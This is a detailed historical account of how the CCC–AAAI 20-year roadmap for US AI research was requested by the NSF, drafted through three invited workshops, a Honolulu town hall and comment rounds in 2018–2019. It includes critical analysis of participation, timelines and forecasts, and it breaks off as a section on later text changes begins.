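# How the CCC–AAAI 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US Was Made

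## Who asked for the roadmap and who was in charge

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* sets out what American researchers should try to achieve in artificial intelligence (AI) over two decades and what the federal government should fund to help them. The computer scientists Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led the work for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Computing Community Consortium (CCC). It began in mid-2018 with a request from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Three invited workshops followed in November 2018 and January 2019, then a town hall on 28 January. A summary came out for comment on 13 March, followed by a full draft on 13 May and the final report on 6 August 2019.

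### The three organisations

The NSF is the US agency that pays for much of the basic research at universities. Its computing arm is the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE).

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) grew out of concerns among CISE officials and senior computing researchers in the mid-2000s. According to *Introduction to the CCC and the CCC Council* (2018), a set of slides for council members, both groups worried about the federal commitment to computing research and a public view of computer science as "yesterday's news". They also thought the field had failed to agree on research visions exciting enough to change that view. The NSF called for proposals, and in 2006 the Computing Research Association (CRA), a membership body for computing research organisations, set up the CCC as one of its standing committees. The NSF funded it under a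 cooperative agreement, which keeps the agency involved in the work. By 2018 the CCC had a small staff and a council of about 20 researchers, most of them professors, and its executive committee held a call with the NSF every two weeks.

AAAI is a scientific society for AI researchers, with more than 4,000 members in 2019. One of its stated aims is to advise the people who plan and fund research. It had worked with the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) before. The CCC's *Artificial Intelligence Working Group* page lists a 2016 workshop on AI for social good that the two held with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

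In a research roadmap, members of a field set goals and dated milestones and recommend how to fund the work. The roadmap gives researchers a common agenda, and agency officials can cite it when they ask for money. The CCC is open about this second use. In its slides, it lists investment in research as one of its goals and warns people proposing a project against too little involvement from the "customer", meaning the agencies that might pay for the research or benefit from it.

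### Who started it

Gil and Selman (2019) wrote in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* that the CCC, as part of its continuing efforts to advance computing research, "reached out to the leadership" of AAAI to head the project. Their account of the project's origin does not include the NSF.

The Computing Community Consortium's *CCC Council Meeting* (2018), the minutes of 19 July 2018, records that the NSF came to the CCC "2-4 weeks ago" to ask for an AI roadmap, which puts the request between about 21 June and 5 July. Two NSF division directors, Ken Calvert and Rance Cleaveland, are listed as participants, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely. The CCC also made the request public, writing on its *2018 Visioning Activities* page that the NSF "has asked" it to organise a roadmap "to help prioritize research investments".

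The two accounts describe successive steps, in which the NSF asked the CCC and the CCC then turned to Gil and Selman. The second step was under way by 19 July, since the minutes already list the pair as "two people from the community". That part of the minutes does not mention AAAI, which may have become a partner later.

This was normal for the CCC, whose slides list "top-down (agency initiated)" as one of the usual ways its projects start, alongside open calls and ideas from the council itself. The agency picked the subject and the timing, and it was also one of the bodies that would receive the recommendations. Someone who read only the final report would probably think researchers had brought the idea to the government. The word "community" in the title can describe the people who supplied the content, but not the origin of the project.

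### The robotics precedent

In the July minutes, the council compared the task to the CCC's Robotics Roadmap of 2009, which "led to the National Robotics Initiative", a federal research programme launched in 2011. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, led the more than 100 experts from universities and industry who developed that roadmap after four meetings in the summer of 2008. They considered what robots might do in manufacturing, healthcare and services after 5, 10 and 15 years.

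The CCC's slides present the rest as a chain of events: the project's leaders held long discussions with agencies, the White House told all agencies in summer 2010 to include robotics in their fiscal year 2012 budgets, and the initiative came a year later. The CCC has a stake in this account because such effects help justify its funding, but most of the outside evidence supports the link.

The most direct statement comes from Farnam Jahanian, who ran CISE at the time. In a letter reproduced in *CISE AD Issues Letter to the Community on Robotics Initiative* (Gianchandani, 2011), he called the CCC roadmap "a definitive report" and the basis of the new programme. That September, in *National Robotics Initiative* (2011), an article for the Computing Research Association's newsletter, he named two key reports, the roadmap and a study of federal computing research by the President's Council of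 Advisors on Science and Technology. The study was hardly independent of the roadmap, since by the CCC's count, its council members made up a third of the study's working group.

The White House gave the roadmap less prominence. *Developing the Next Generation of Robots* (2011), by Tom Kalil and Sridhar Kota of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, listed four reasons for making robotics a priority. The first three were that robots could serve many national needs, the technology was near a "tipping point", and robotics was useful in teaching science. The fourth was that researchers "such as the Computing Community Consortium" and agency programme managers had developed a shared vision and a technical agenda.

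The 2010 budget instruction is the weakest part of the case that the robotics roadmap led to the initiative. *Science and Technology Priorities for the FY 2012 Budget* (Orszag and Holdren, 2010) did ask agencies to support robotics, but only in a single line on advanced manufacturing that also covered cyber-physical systems and flexible manufacturing. It did not mention the roadmap or order every agency to budget for robots. On this evidence, the roadmap gave the initiative much of its technical content and showed that researchers agreed on a direction. The administration had its own reasons for wanting the programme, which it launched as part of a plan for American manufacturing. The initiative offered up to $70 million in research funding from the NSF and three other agencies, so the council had some reason to hope that an AI roadmap would lead to funding too.

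### What the council expected

The July minutes are rough notes. The note-taker wrote, "Sounds like things are gearing up for a big announcement in 2020", and concluded that the CCC had one year to finish. The minutes don't record who would make the announcement or what it would be about.

A speaker recorded as "David", almost certainly David Parkes of Harvard, the only council member of that name, said that "AI is much more than deep learning" and that the report had to be very clear about this. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was behind most of the AI advances then in the news. A roadmap confined to it would have left out researchers who worked on reasoning, planning or the representation of knowledge. Gil and Selman took up this point in their introduction, describing machine learning as one of many areas of AI. Another participant wanted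 the roadmap to connect to core computing subjects such as systems and programming languages, as the robotics roadmap had done.

Other remarks were about who should take part. Maja Matarić, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, wanted help from outside the council, which was "overbooked". Ian Foster of the University of Chicago asked whether the project would include the Department of Energy and was told "Yes, very much so". Matarić and Elizabeth Bradley, the CCC's vice chair, warned that the matter was "very political" and that some people would be angry if they were left out. The council decided that day to start with a small working group: Matarić, Bradley, Parkes, Nina Mishra of Amazon and "Greg H", presumably Gregory Hager, a former CCC chair. The minutes record no decision on how to choose the wider group of participants.

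### The federal setting and the public announcement

By then the White House had taken up AI itself. On 10 May 2018 it held a summit with industry, which the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) described in its *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018). GeekWire reported that the White House used the summit to set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of government officials that would advise on research priorities and help build partnerships with researchers and companies. The committee first met in June. On 27 June it and OSTP approved a new interagency working group on AI research, according to the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* page. The NSF seems to have made its request during a two-week period that includes that date. The timing suggests a link between the approval and the request,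 but the July minutes do not connect them.

Calvert told the council in July that the NSF's CISE directorate had been presenting on AI to a science board made up of people from other fields, with questions as basic as "What is AI?" and "Are we in an era of hype?" He also said the directorate's budget was down 1.5 percent.

On 31 July, the budget office and OSTP issued their annual memo telling agencies which research to favour in their budget requests, *FY 2020 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Mulvaney and Kratsios, 2018). ASME's *White House Establishes FY2020 Research and Development Priorities* (2018) lists the memo's eight priority areas, one of which AI shared with quantum information science and strategic computing. The Robotics Roadmap came out more than a year before robotics appeared in the equivalent memo, whereas AI was on the list over three months before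 the first AI workshop met. The new roadmap could therefore affect how agencies spent money on AI, but it came too late to be the reason AI first became a priority.

The CCC announced the project on 20 September 2018 in a blog post, *A Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (Wright, 2018), which described it as "in support of the Administrations' efforts in this area". University and industry researchers would meet with representatives of federal agencies at a series of workshops, and the roadmap would follow in spring 2019. It was meant to "inform future federal priorities", including investment in AI research. Wright credited CISE with "supporting" the initiative and named Henry Kautz, the NSF division director responsible for AI, as helping to coordinate it, but did not mention that the NSF had asked for the roadmap. The post also cited the robotics precedent, so the hope of a new federal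 programme was public from the start.

### The people in charge

Gil, of the University of Southern California, works on knowledge-based systems and software that helps scientists analyse data. Selman, of Cornell University, is known for research on automated reasoning, especially methods for solving very large logical problems. Neither had built a career on deep learning, which suited the breadth the council wanted.

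Gil and Selman's positions in AAAI changed during the project. In September 2018, Wright introduced Gil as AAAI's president-elect and mentioned no AAAI office for Selman. By May 2019, Gil was president and Selman was president-elect, and the final report uses those titles. The report's phrase about reaching out to AAAI's "leadership" therefore describes Gil's position at the outset better than Selman's.

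Each workshop had two chairs, whose names were settled by the time of the Computing Community Consortium's *CCC Council Meeting* (2018) slides of 16 November:

- Marie desJardins (Simmons University) and Ken Forbus (Northwestern University) for integrated intelligence
- Kathy McKeown (Columbia University) and Dan Weld (University of Washington) for interaction between people and AI systems
- Tom Dietterich (Oregon State University) and Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University) for learning

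The steering committee came entirely from the CCC. The final report lists its members as Bradley, Matarić and Parkes from the July working group; Mark Hill of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who chaired the CCC; Daniel Lopresti of Lehigh University; and Ann Drobnis, the CCC's director.

Gil and Selman's May 2019 draft lists a seventh name, Nina Mishra of Amazon. She had been in the working group from the start, and the Computing Community Consortium's *CCC Council Call* (2019) records a "Nina" still commenting on the roadmap on 9 April. Her name may have been dropped from the final report because her council term was due to end in June 2019, between the two versions, but Matarić's term was due to end in the same month and she stayed on the list. Mishra was the only listed leader from a company. The final report discusses the balance between industry and academic research at length, but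 of the 14 leaders it names, 13 were at universities and one was on the CCC's staff. Companies did send researchers to the workshops.

### The money

Gil and Selman acknowledged two NSF grants, numbers 1136993 and 1734706. Grantome, a database of research awards, lists the first at $8,374,862 for October 2012 to September 2019. That money went to the CRA to run the whole CCC, so it doesn't show what the roadmap cost. The second grant is probably the award that began in April 2018. According to its 2018 slides, the CCC usually provided $10,000 to $200,000 for projects of this kind, to fund one to three meetings. The money covered meeting expenses and support for participants, but not salaries. If the roadmap followed those terms, the researchers who led it received no pay from the project.

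The final report also includes the usual disclaimer for NSF-funded work that its opinions and recommendations are the authors' and not necessarily the NSF's. The suggested citation lists two authors, Gil and Selman. Formally, then, the recommendations did not bind the NSF, which had requested them, or the many other researchers who took part.

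## How three invited workshops set the research agenda

Most of the roadmap's technical content came from three two-day workshops, each with about 30 researchers. Gil and Selman designed the series and gave each workshop a theme, and these themes became the three technical parts of the final report.

| Theme | Date | Place | Chairs | Researchers listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated intelligence | 14–15 November 2018 | Chicago | Marie desJardins, Ken Forbus | 27 |
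| Meaningful interaction | 8–9 January 2019 | Denver | Kathy McKeown, Dan Weld | 32 |
| Self-aware learning | 17–18 January 2019 | San Francisco | Tom Dietterich, Fei-Fei Li | 31 |

Only the first workshop, in Chicago, took place in 2018. Wright (2019), in *Request Comments on Draft*, mistakenly included it when dating the series to "Winter 2019". The San Francisco workshop opened eight days after the Denver workshop ended, and its participants spent their last session preparing for the town hall ten days later.

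### The three themes

Integrated intelligence means combining abilities that researchers usually build separately, such as language, planning, memory and vision, in one system. The Computing Community Consortium's *Overview of Core Technical Areas of AI Research Roadmap* described most AI research as work on single techniques and isolated problems. It proposed a "science of integration" that would compare ways of organising a whole system, and left open whether the best design would be a set of modules or something more uniform. This part of the roadmap also called for systems that adapt to one person or organisation over many years ("contextualized AI"), open stores of machine-readable knowledge, and closer study of human intelligence.

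Meaningful interaction is about how people and AI systems communicate and work together. The Computing Community Consortium's *A Research Roadmap for Meaningful Interaction* pointed out that the voice assistants of the time could handle a short command but not a conversation that built on earlier exchanges. Researchers would have to combine speech with gestures, facial expressions and sensor data, and build systems that could work in a team. Two further aims were to help people deal with each other online, for example by detecting false claims, and to make systems explain themselves well enough to earn trust. The brief on the consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap Workshop 2* page also asked for applications that could affect society "with increased investment", so participants knew they were helping to argue for more funding.

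Self-aware learning refers to machine learning systems that track their own competence and can warn users when their answers are unreliable. The term has nothing to do with consciousness. For instance, a diagnostic system trained at a university hospital may fail at a veterans' hospital because the patients are different, and it should be able to detect this. The theme also covered learning from few examples, learning about cause and effect, and learning in robots.

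The third workshop was originally called "Learning and Robotics". That name appears in the Computing Community Consortium's council slides of 16 November 2018 and in one slide of *Developing a 20-Year AI Research Roadmap for the US*, the town hall presentation that Gil, Selman and colleagues (2019) gave in January. When the workshop was renamed, robotics became one of four technical areas.

Comparing the November and January slides gives some idea of how much the participants could change. Each workshop had three planned topics in November and four technical areas by January. Chicago's extra area, contextualized AI, probably came from the participants, because "Lifelong Personal AIs" appears among the first results that the council saw the day after the workshop. San Francisco's extra area was "robust and trustworthy learning", which the organisers may have added beforehand, since it was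 already the first group topic on the agenda.

### From breakout groups to dated milestones

The three workshops followed much the same timetable. On the first morning, the chairs gave an overview and participants split into breakout groups by technical area. They reported back to the whole room, then split up again in the afternoon by societal driver, meaning an area of public benefit such as health or education. The agenda on the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap Workshop 1* page lists three technical groups and five societal driver groups for Chicago. With 27 researchers present, that works out to about nine people per technical group and five or six per driver group.

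On the second day the Denver and San Francisco groups met again, while the Chicago participants discussed how to organise the report and what to leave to the other two workshops. All three meetings also made time for wider questions, such as how AI research is funded and what the growth of industry laboratories meant for universities. The San Francisco agenda, on the Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap Workshop 3* page, included time to write one-page reports before people left. The timetables allowed four hours of group work in Chicago, a little over five in San Francisco and five and a half in Denver. That is little time to plan 20 years of research, so a good deal of the detail must have come later, in the drafting.

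Vignettes were one of the two main forms in which the groups' ideas reached the report. Each is a short imagined scene of a future AI system in use, tied to a societal driver. The final report has 18, with eight for integrated intelligence and five for each of the other themes. In one, set in 2036, a small manufacturer's AI adviser reads about unrest in Indonesia and works out that security forces will leave the Strait of Malacca, piracy will rise and the company's shipments will be late. The managers line up other suppliers in time. The scene is followed by a list of the research needed to make it possible. Vignettes show an official or a member of Congress what the money might buy, but they assume the research has succeeded and give no estimate of its cost or chances of success.

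The second form was the stretch goal, a statement of what a line of research should achieve by 2040, with earlier milestones leading up to it. Gil and Selman wrote that participants set milestones at 5, 10 and 15 years. In the part on self-aware learning, only six of the 11 sets of milestones follow that pattern. The other five, including all three on robots, have milestones at 5, 10 and 20 years, so the last milestone has the same deadline as the stretch goal. The editors apparently did not standardize the groups' work.

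After each workshop, the chairs edited a draft report based on the discussions and sent it to the participants for comment. Gil and Selman do not say who wrote the first drafts or how participants settled disagreements, and none of the three workshop agendas includes a vote.

### One example, from driver to milestone

An idea from the San Francisco workshop appears on the January slides as "Game design startup" and became Vignette 15 in the final report. Its societal driver is business innovation and competitiveness.

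Juan is an artist who wants to sell personalised board games that use augmented reality. A design program plays each game with him, watches how much he enjoys it and suggests changes to the rules. When he is satisfied, he sends the design to a local manufacturer, who quickly teaches a robot to build and package the game. The robot can handle pieces that differ from customer to customer and are made of almost any material. Testers have prototypes the next morning and love them. The robot then passes on what it has learned to hundreds of robots at other sites, which must each adapt the lessons to their own hardware and software.

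Gil and Selman list three research challenges for this scene. The design program must understand Juan's intentions from video, sound, speech and body sensors. Both the program and the robots must transfer what they learn in one setting to another. The robots must also learn from spoken instructions and demonstrations, and handle both rigid and soft objects.

The technical chapter takes up the last challenge in detail. Industrial robots of the time did repetitive, exactly specified tasks, often in workspaces that engineers had arranged around them. Research robots could pick up rigid objects or cloth in the laboratory, but threading a cable through a small hole or mixing flour into batter was much harder, because lighting, stiffness and thickness vary. The writers thought such knowledge too complex for engineers to program by hand, so robots would have to learn it from real and simulated experience.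 Their stretch goal was that by 2040 every robot should be able to handle objects safely and skilfully in ordinary human surroundings, and draw on a shared online store of knowledge. The milestones were:

- **5 years:** robots combine data from several sensors to work reliably in cluttered scenes, and learn from instruction and demonstration by people who are not experts.
- **10 years:** robots handle unfamiliar rigid and soft objects and liquids, learn by observing the world around them, and work safely near people in homes and eldercare.
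- **20 years:** robots handle arbitrary objects in unstructured places, go on learning throughout their working lives, and physically assist people, for example in care of the elderly.

Counting back from 2040 puts the milestones at about 2025, 2030 and 2040. The first date has passed, but it is hard to judge whether robots met that milestone, because it specifies no success rate or test. A robot that picked the right object out of a cluttered drawer nine times in ten might count as a success or a failure. An agency that wanted to use the milestones to measure progress would have had to write its own tests.

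### The forecast about general intelligence

In the introduction to the May 2019 draft, Gil and Selman wrote that no AI system of the day had general intelligent capabilities, and predicted that after the roadmap's 20 years AI systems would still be "far from having general intelligent capabilities". They kept this forecast word for word in the final report. They gave no argument for it and did not attribute it to any of the workshops. The part on self-aware learning is more ambitious in tone, as it describes general AI as the field's ultimate goal and predicts progress towards it.

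Gil and Selman did not define general capabilities, but the same introduction includes a passage from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence that treats human versatility as the natural benchmark. The passage's examples include reasoning, using language, proving theorems, playing games, summarising information and writing histories.

By late 2026, with 13 years of the forecast period left, a single model can do work across much of that list, so "far from" general no longer describes it well.

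Six months after the final report, Gil made more specific predictions about science in a talk that she wrote and Selman delivered in her absence, summarised in *CCC @ AAAS 2020* (Douglas, 2020). She predicted that AI systems would independently reproduce major published findings by 2030, could serve as research assistants by 2035, and might by 2040 be co-authors that pursued hypotheses of their own. Such a co-author would need many of the abilities in the Stanford passage, so these predictions do not fit easily with Gil and Selman's published forecast.

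The mistaken forecast matters because the roadmap's milestones treat conversation, causal reasoning and robot control as separate lines of work, each with its own 20-year schedule. They are little help to an agency planning for one model that advances on several of these at once. The part on integrated intelligence came closest to allowing for such a model by leaving open the choice between modules and a uniform system.

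### Who was in the room

Gil and Selman count 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners. The participant lists in their appendix have 100 entries, nine of which are for staff of the CCC or the Computing Research Association. That leaves 91, but this is a count of entries and not of people. Stephanie Milani appears twice in the Chicago list, under two universities. Gil, Selman and Cynthia Matuszek of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, went to all three workshops, while Bradley, Dietterich and Brian Scassellati of Yale went to two. Without the repeats, 81 researchers took part:

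| Affiliation given in the lists | People |
|---|---|
| University only | 66 |
| Company only | 10 |
| University and company | 3 |
| Government or defence laboratory | 2 |

The number of academic institutions is also too high. The lists contain 35, even counting the Boulder and Denver campuses of the University of Colorado separately, and including the two laboratories would raise the total only to 37. The number of companies, nine, is correct: Amazon, Apple, Capital One, Google, Megagon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PARC and Vicarious. Three of these, Apple, Megagon and NVIDIA, were represented only by people who also had a university post.

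Wright's May 2019 post gives a larger figure, "more than one hundred AI professionals", for the whole process up to that point. This is plausible, because the May draft acknowledges 21 advisers and contributors who are not on the workshop lists. Adding them to the 81 participants makes 102 people.

The miscounts are small, look like clerical errors, and matter less than the balance between universities and companies. About four in five of the 81 participants worked only at a university, and 13 had any stated tie to a company. Academics therefore dominated the discussions behind a report that asks the government for large new resources for academic research. They stood to benefit from that request, though this does not make it wrong. Michigan and Washington each had six participants and the University of Southern California had five, together about a fifth of the total. In Denver, eight of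 the 32 researchers came from the chairs' universities, Columbia and Washington.

The lists include almost no one from federal agencies, although Wright had announced in September 2018 that agency representatives would take part. The only listed participants from government or defence research are David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory and Javona White Bear of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. No officials from the NSF or the Department of Energy are listed, though some may have attended. If the NSF was absent, researchers could speak more freely, since it had asked for the roadmap.

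### Attendance by invitation

In their January slides, Gil and colleagues described the meetings as "3 small by-invitation workshops". Anyone could subscribe to announcements or email ideas to the CCC, but neither guaranteed an invitation. The workshop pages give no criteria for choosing participants. Matarić and Bradley had expected people who were left out to be angry. Nearly everyone was left out, since there were 81 places and AAAI alone had more than 4,000 members.

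The executive summary of the May draft nevertheless claimed "broad representation from the AI community". The claim is reasonable for subject matter, since the workshops covered reasoning, language, robotics and human psychology as well as deep learning, as the council had wanted. It is weaker for the people who would use or live with the technology. The vignettes feature a night nurse, a factory workforce and police trainees, but no participant is listed as affiliated with a hospital, a trade union or a police force.

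Still, there were good practical reasons to keep the meetings small. Participants had to agree on what a robot should be able to do in 5, 10 and 20 years, and a group of six or nine can work that out in an afternoon. The more than 500 people who later came to the town hall could respond to a draft but could hardly have written one together. The CCC had also succeeded with a limited group of experts on its earlier robotics roadmap. An open meeting would have had its own bias towards people with the time and travel money to attend.

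These arguments justify having a small invited group do the drafting, but they justify settling the themes in private less well, because the CCC could have asked for written suggestions first. The federal government had just done this for the update of its own AI research plan, inviting public responses by 26 October 2018, less than three weeks before the Chicago workshop. The CCC opened its roadmap to general comment only after the workshops. By then the structure was in place. The three themes on the council's November slides are the same as those in the final report, except that "Learning and Robotics" was renamed.

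## The town hall and the rounds of comment

Most AI researchers were not invited to the workshops and first saw the roadmap at a town hall on 28 January 2019. They could respond again when the CCC posted a summary in March and a full draft in May. Meanwhile, the organisers heard from federal agencies and the CCC's council.

### The town hall in Honolulu

The town hall was an evening session at AAAI's annual conference in Honolulu. According to AAAI's programme, the roadmap would offer guidance to "US funding agencies and Congress", and the chairs wanted feedback from the AAAI community. The programme listed all eight chairs as speakers. *AI Roadmap is Presented to the Community at the AAAI Conference* (Drobnis, 2019) named only six, leaving out McKeown and Li.

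Gil and Selman put the audience at more than 500. Simmons University's *Mapping the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a short article about desJardins, gives about 600. Even the lower figure is more than five times the number of researchers who attended the workshops. The town hall almost certainly took place on 28 January, the date given in the AAAI programme, the final report and the timeline in the slides. The slides are marked 27 January, with the wrong year on the title slide, and the Simmons article gives the 29th.

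The chairs spoke for about 50 minutes and took questions for another 50. Gil and colleagues called the contents of their slides "interim ideas" and made four proposals: a national platform of shared data, software and computing; larger and longer-lasting grants; broader AI education; and more work on AI policy and ethics. They compared the proposed shared resources with the Hubble telescope and the Human Genome Project, which no single professor could have built. The slides listed research topics and vignette titles but no dated milestones, so the audience had little chance to question the timing of the research goals.

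Selman argued for a shared national knowledge graph, a database of facts linked by their relationships. The technology news site VentureBeat quoted him as saying that common sense and a true grasp of language require "a good, large knowledge graph". Google was building one, but academic researchers could not use it, so he wanted the country to develop its own, managed by an institute or centre. Language models have since learned most of these abilities from ordinary text without a national knowledge graph, so Selman was wrong about what the technology needed. His concern about access was better founded, because companies built the leading models with computing power that universities could not match.

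Drobnis reported that the discussion was "extremely positive about the need for such a roadmap". She quoted only one speaker, Ed Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, who said the field needed "an army of AI stars, not just a platoon". She took him to mean that it would be very hard to train enough people under current conditions. Neither was a neutral observer, since Drobnis sat on the steering committee and Gil and Selman listed Feigenbaum among the project's advisers in the May draft. The audience was also made up of AI researchers, who could be expected to favor more support for their field. AAAI put a recording of the session online, but the written accounts quote nobody else from the floor and mention no objections.

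Citing the roadmap's "major implications", VentureBeat covered the town hall before there was a draft to read, which it said it did not normally do. Its reporter, Khari Johnson, was surprised by how often the speakers returned to human intelligence and trust. A second VentureBeat article, *20-year AI research roadmap calls for lifetime assistants and national labs* (2019), quoted another of Selman's remarks from the session, that if researchers did not address the challenges of AI, "others will and might force things on us that we actually don't like".

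This seems to have been the only town hall. The project page of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) lists one, at the AAAI meeting. The *CCC Council Call Notes* (2019), from 12 February, mention an "AAAS townhall" (American Association for the Advancement of Science), but this is probably a mistake for AAAI. The council's March slides list four CCC sessions at that year's AAAS meeting, and none was about the roadmap. The AAAS session that Douglas described took place in February 2020, too late to affect the text.

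### Agencies and the March summary

In the week before the 12 February call, the CCC met with the NSF and with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Drobnis told the council that DARPA thought an AI office would be good but "might be a target", a phrase she did not explain, and that spreading AI across its programmes would also be good.

President Trump had just signed an executive order on American leadership in AI. "Peter", presumably Peter Harsha of the Computing Research Association (CRA), said the CCC would have written it in much the same way. He saw a "window of opportunity", with six months to work with the agencies while they made their plans, which gave the organisers a reason to hurry. He hoped the roadmap would also feed into an effort in Congress.

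The summary came out on 13 March. It had two pages of text and a one-page diagram, and covered the research themes, the obstacles facing universities and the recommendations. Like the January slides, it had no milestones. Gil and Selman later wrote that the CCC posted it "for preliminary comment". But Drobnis told VentureBeat at the time that she planned to invite comments later in the month, when a longer version would be ready, so some readers may not have realised they could already respond. Gil and Selman also wrote that they had collected and incorporated "numerous suggestions" by May, but did not say how many or give examples.

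CCC representatives also held meetings in Washington. On the council's April call, Bradley said that "a lot of people" had brought up security and national security, which the council agreed to add to the text. The minutes do not identify these people.

### The council's questions in April

The fullest account of criticism is in the Computing Community Consortium's minutes of 9 April, when council members discussed the draft with Selman. Gil is not on the attendance list. The speakers were mostly friendly to the project, but several of their questions could have come from a sceptical official.

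Nina Mishra of Amazon told Selman he had done "a great job", then asked what problem the roadmap would solve that nobody else would. She wanted it to stress the benefit to society rather than to shareholders. She also asked, "Why is this 20 years instead of 5 years?" The minutes record no answer. The May draft partly answers her by arguing that companies mostly look for practical, near-term solutions while universities ask many of the long-term questions. That is a reason to fund long-term research, but it does not explain why the plan should cover 20 years rather than ten.

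"Beth", almost certainly Beth Mynatt of Georgia Tech, asked how the roadmap could request a large public investment when AI was already thriving. She was not sure that the draft had "captured the WHY". Selman replied that the big technology companies would build most of the infrastructure for themselves and leave other parts of society without it. Google would share a great deal, he said, but never everything, so outsiders could not build the same resources. Many different people could build on shared public resources.

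Suresh Venkatasubramanian of the University of Utah gave an example recorded in the minutes as the "Sloan Visional Observation survey". He probably meant the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which gives astronomers a common set of data. Selman liked the comparison and said the draft already used the human genome as a similar example.

Mishra was not fully satisfied. She said that a knowledge graph was not the output, and that funders would want to see what researchers could do with it, for example in a smart home. Selman answered that a few thousand researchers could do that kind of work once the graph existed. Existing academic projects each had only a few professors and postdoctoral researchers, too few to build the graph, which is why he wanted a national project. But this did not resolve Mishra's concern, because the graph's value would still depend on uses that nobody had yet demonstrated.

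Mynatt also asked whether Selman could explain the three research themes to "your next door neighbor". She wanted a plain description of what success would look like. Selman said the vignettes were meant to do this and suggested moving some of them into the summary.

Other members wanted more on diversity, opportunities for undergraduates, and links with other fields of computing. Bradley warned that some readers would worry about losing their jobs to AI. Holly Rushmeier of Yale answered that people could have good jobs working with AI, and that this would help the country compete. Venkatasubramanian wanted a stronger case that universities were well placed to carry on the work.

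The council then discussed who else should see the draft. "Ben", probably Ben Zorn of Microsoft, wanted feedback from "principals at companies", and the minutes list Jeff Dean of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Michael Jordan, who was in fact a professor at Berkeley and had attended the San Francisco workshop. Matarić offered more names and said that the more people gave feedback before the release, "the less griping there will be when the final comes out".

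Matarić also said that the draft already included commentary "from Henry". If she meant Henry Kautz of the NSF, the agency commented on the full text before the public could.

The approach to companies seems to have produced little at first. The Computing Community Consortium's minutes for 4 June, a week after public comments closed, record that Ben asked whether industry had given any feedback and Drobnis replied, "Not yet". Ben suggested Dean again. Horvitz was already one of the project's advisers, so Drobnis may have meant only that industry had not responded to the May draft. The final report does not thank Dean or LeCun.

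### The timetable

The CCC and the chairs announced several dates for the full draft and the final report:

| Date of plan | Source | Full draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Gil and colleagues | February | April |
| 14 March | VentureBeat | Later in March | April |
| 25 March | Computing Community Consortium | Mid-April | May |
| 13 May | Gil and Selman | Released that day | By July |
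| Actual date | | 13 May | 6 August |

The January plan had allowed a feedback period in "Feb-March", which could have lasted a month or more. The draft came out more than ten weeks late, and the comment period lasted 15 days. The sources give no reason for the delays, although the council's comments in April must have required some rewriting.

### The May draft and the people who commented

The draft that Wright announced on 13 May had 117 pages, including 72 on the three research themes and 22 on the recommendations. The announcement was the first time the CCC had asked the general public to comment on the milestones. Readers could submit comments through an online form until 28 May, and Wright posted a reminder on 21 May. ACM SIGAI's *Events and Announcements* (2019) passed the request on to the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI.

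By 4 June, CRA staff had sorted the comments and the organisers had ranked them by priority. Mark Hill, the CCC's chair, told the council that some commenters had pointed out things the draft had missed, and mentioned school education. There were also "a bunch of comments" on security and ethics. Drobnis thought the draft had been well received and said people understood that it was not final.

The acknowledgements give some idea of who responded. The final report thanks 16 people and two organisations that the May draft did not. The organisations are ACM's US Technology Policy Committee and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Some of the people have worked on subjects that Hill mentioned. David Touretzky and Christina Gardner-McCune worked on guidelines for teaching AI in schools, and Karen Levy and Andrew Selbst study the social and legal effects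 of technology. At least three of the 16 already had connections to the project. Vincent Conitzer and Finale Doshi-Velez had attended workshops, and Juliana Freire appears to have been on the CCC council.

The list is weak evidence, however, because it does not separate people who sent comments from those who helped in other ways. Gil and Selman also added a disclaimer that the report did not necessarily reflect the contributors' views, so being listed does not imply endorsement.

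The May draft already listed Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre, as one of six advisers, along with Feigenbaum, Horvitz, Ron Brachman, Henrik Christensen and Barbara Grosz. The final report adds Harsha. The organisers could therefore draw on Russell's advice before the comment period opened, and the centre had some connection to the roadmap through him.

The CCC does not appear to have published the comments or any replies to them. In August, Wright (2019) thanked the commenters in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released*, but did not name them or describe their comments. CRA's October newsletter item, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US* (2019), reported that the final version incorporated the comments. Gil and Selman's account of the process ends with the release of the May draft.

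As a result, it is impossible to tell what ACM or the Berkeley centre asked for, or whether they got it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was more open about its consultation on AI standards that spring, and its website includes the reply from the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

### Was 15 days enough?

The comment period had only 11 working days, counting the first and the last, and ran through the Memorial Day weekend. A specialist could read one chapter in that time and point out a mistake or a missing topic. The comments on school education show what a short consultation can achieve.

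A scientific society would have found it hard to ask its members for their views and agree on a response before the deadline. Hospitals, unions and other groups absent from the workshops might not have heard about the draft by then. Readers could object to the three themes, but the CCC was unlikely to start again on a report it meant to finish by July.

In the CCC's defence, this was the last of several opportunities. Researchers had been able to email ideas since the workshops, ask questions in Honolulu and read the summary in March. Waiting also had some drawbacks, since agencies were already planning their response to the executive order. But the earlier opportunities did not let outsiders examine the full text, and the final report then took another ten weeks. The CCC could have accepted comments until the end of June and still had five weeks for revisions before 6 August, although in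 May it did not know it would need that long.

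## How the text changed before release, and how it was used

The recommendations survive in four main versions: the January slides, the March summary, the May draft and the final report. Another set of slides is dated 2 May 2019, eleven days before the full draft came out. The three research themes stayed the same throughout, but the list of things the government should fund changed, as did the reasons for funding them.

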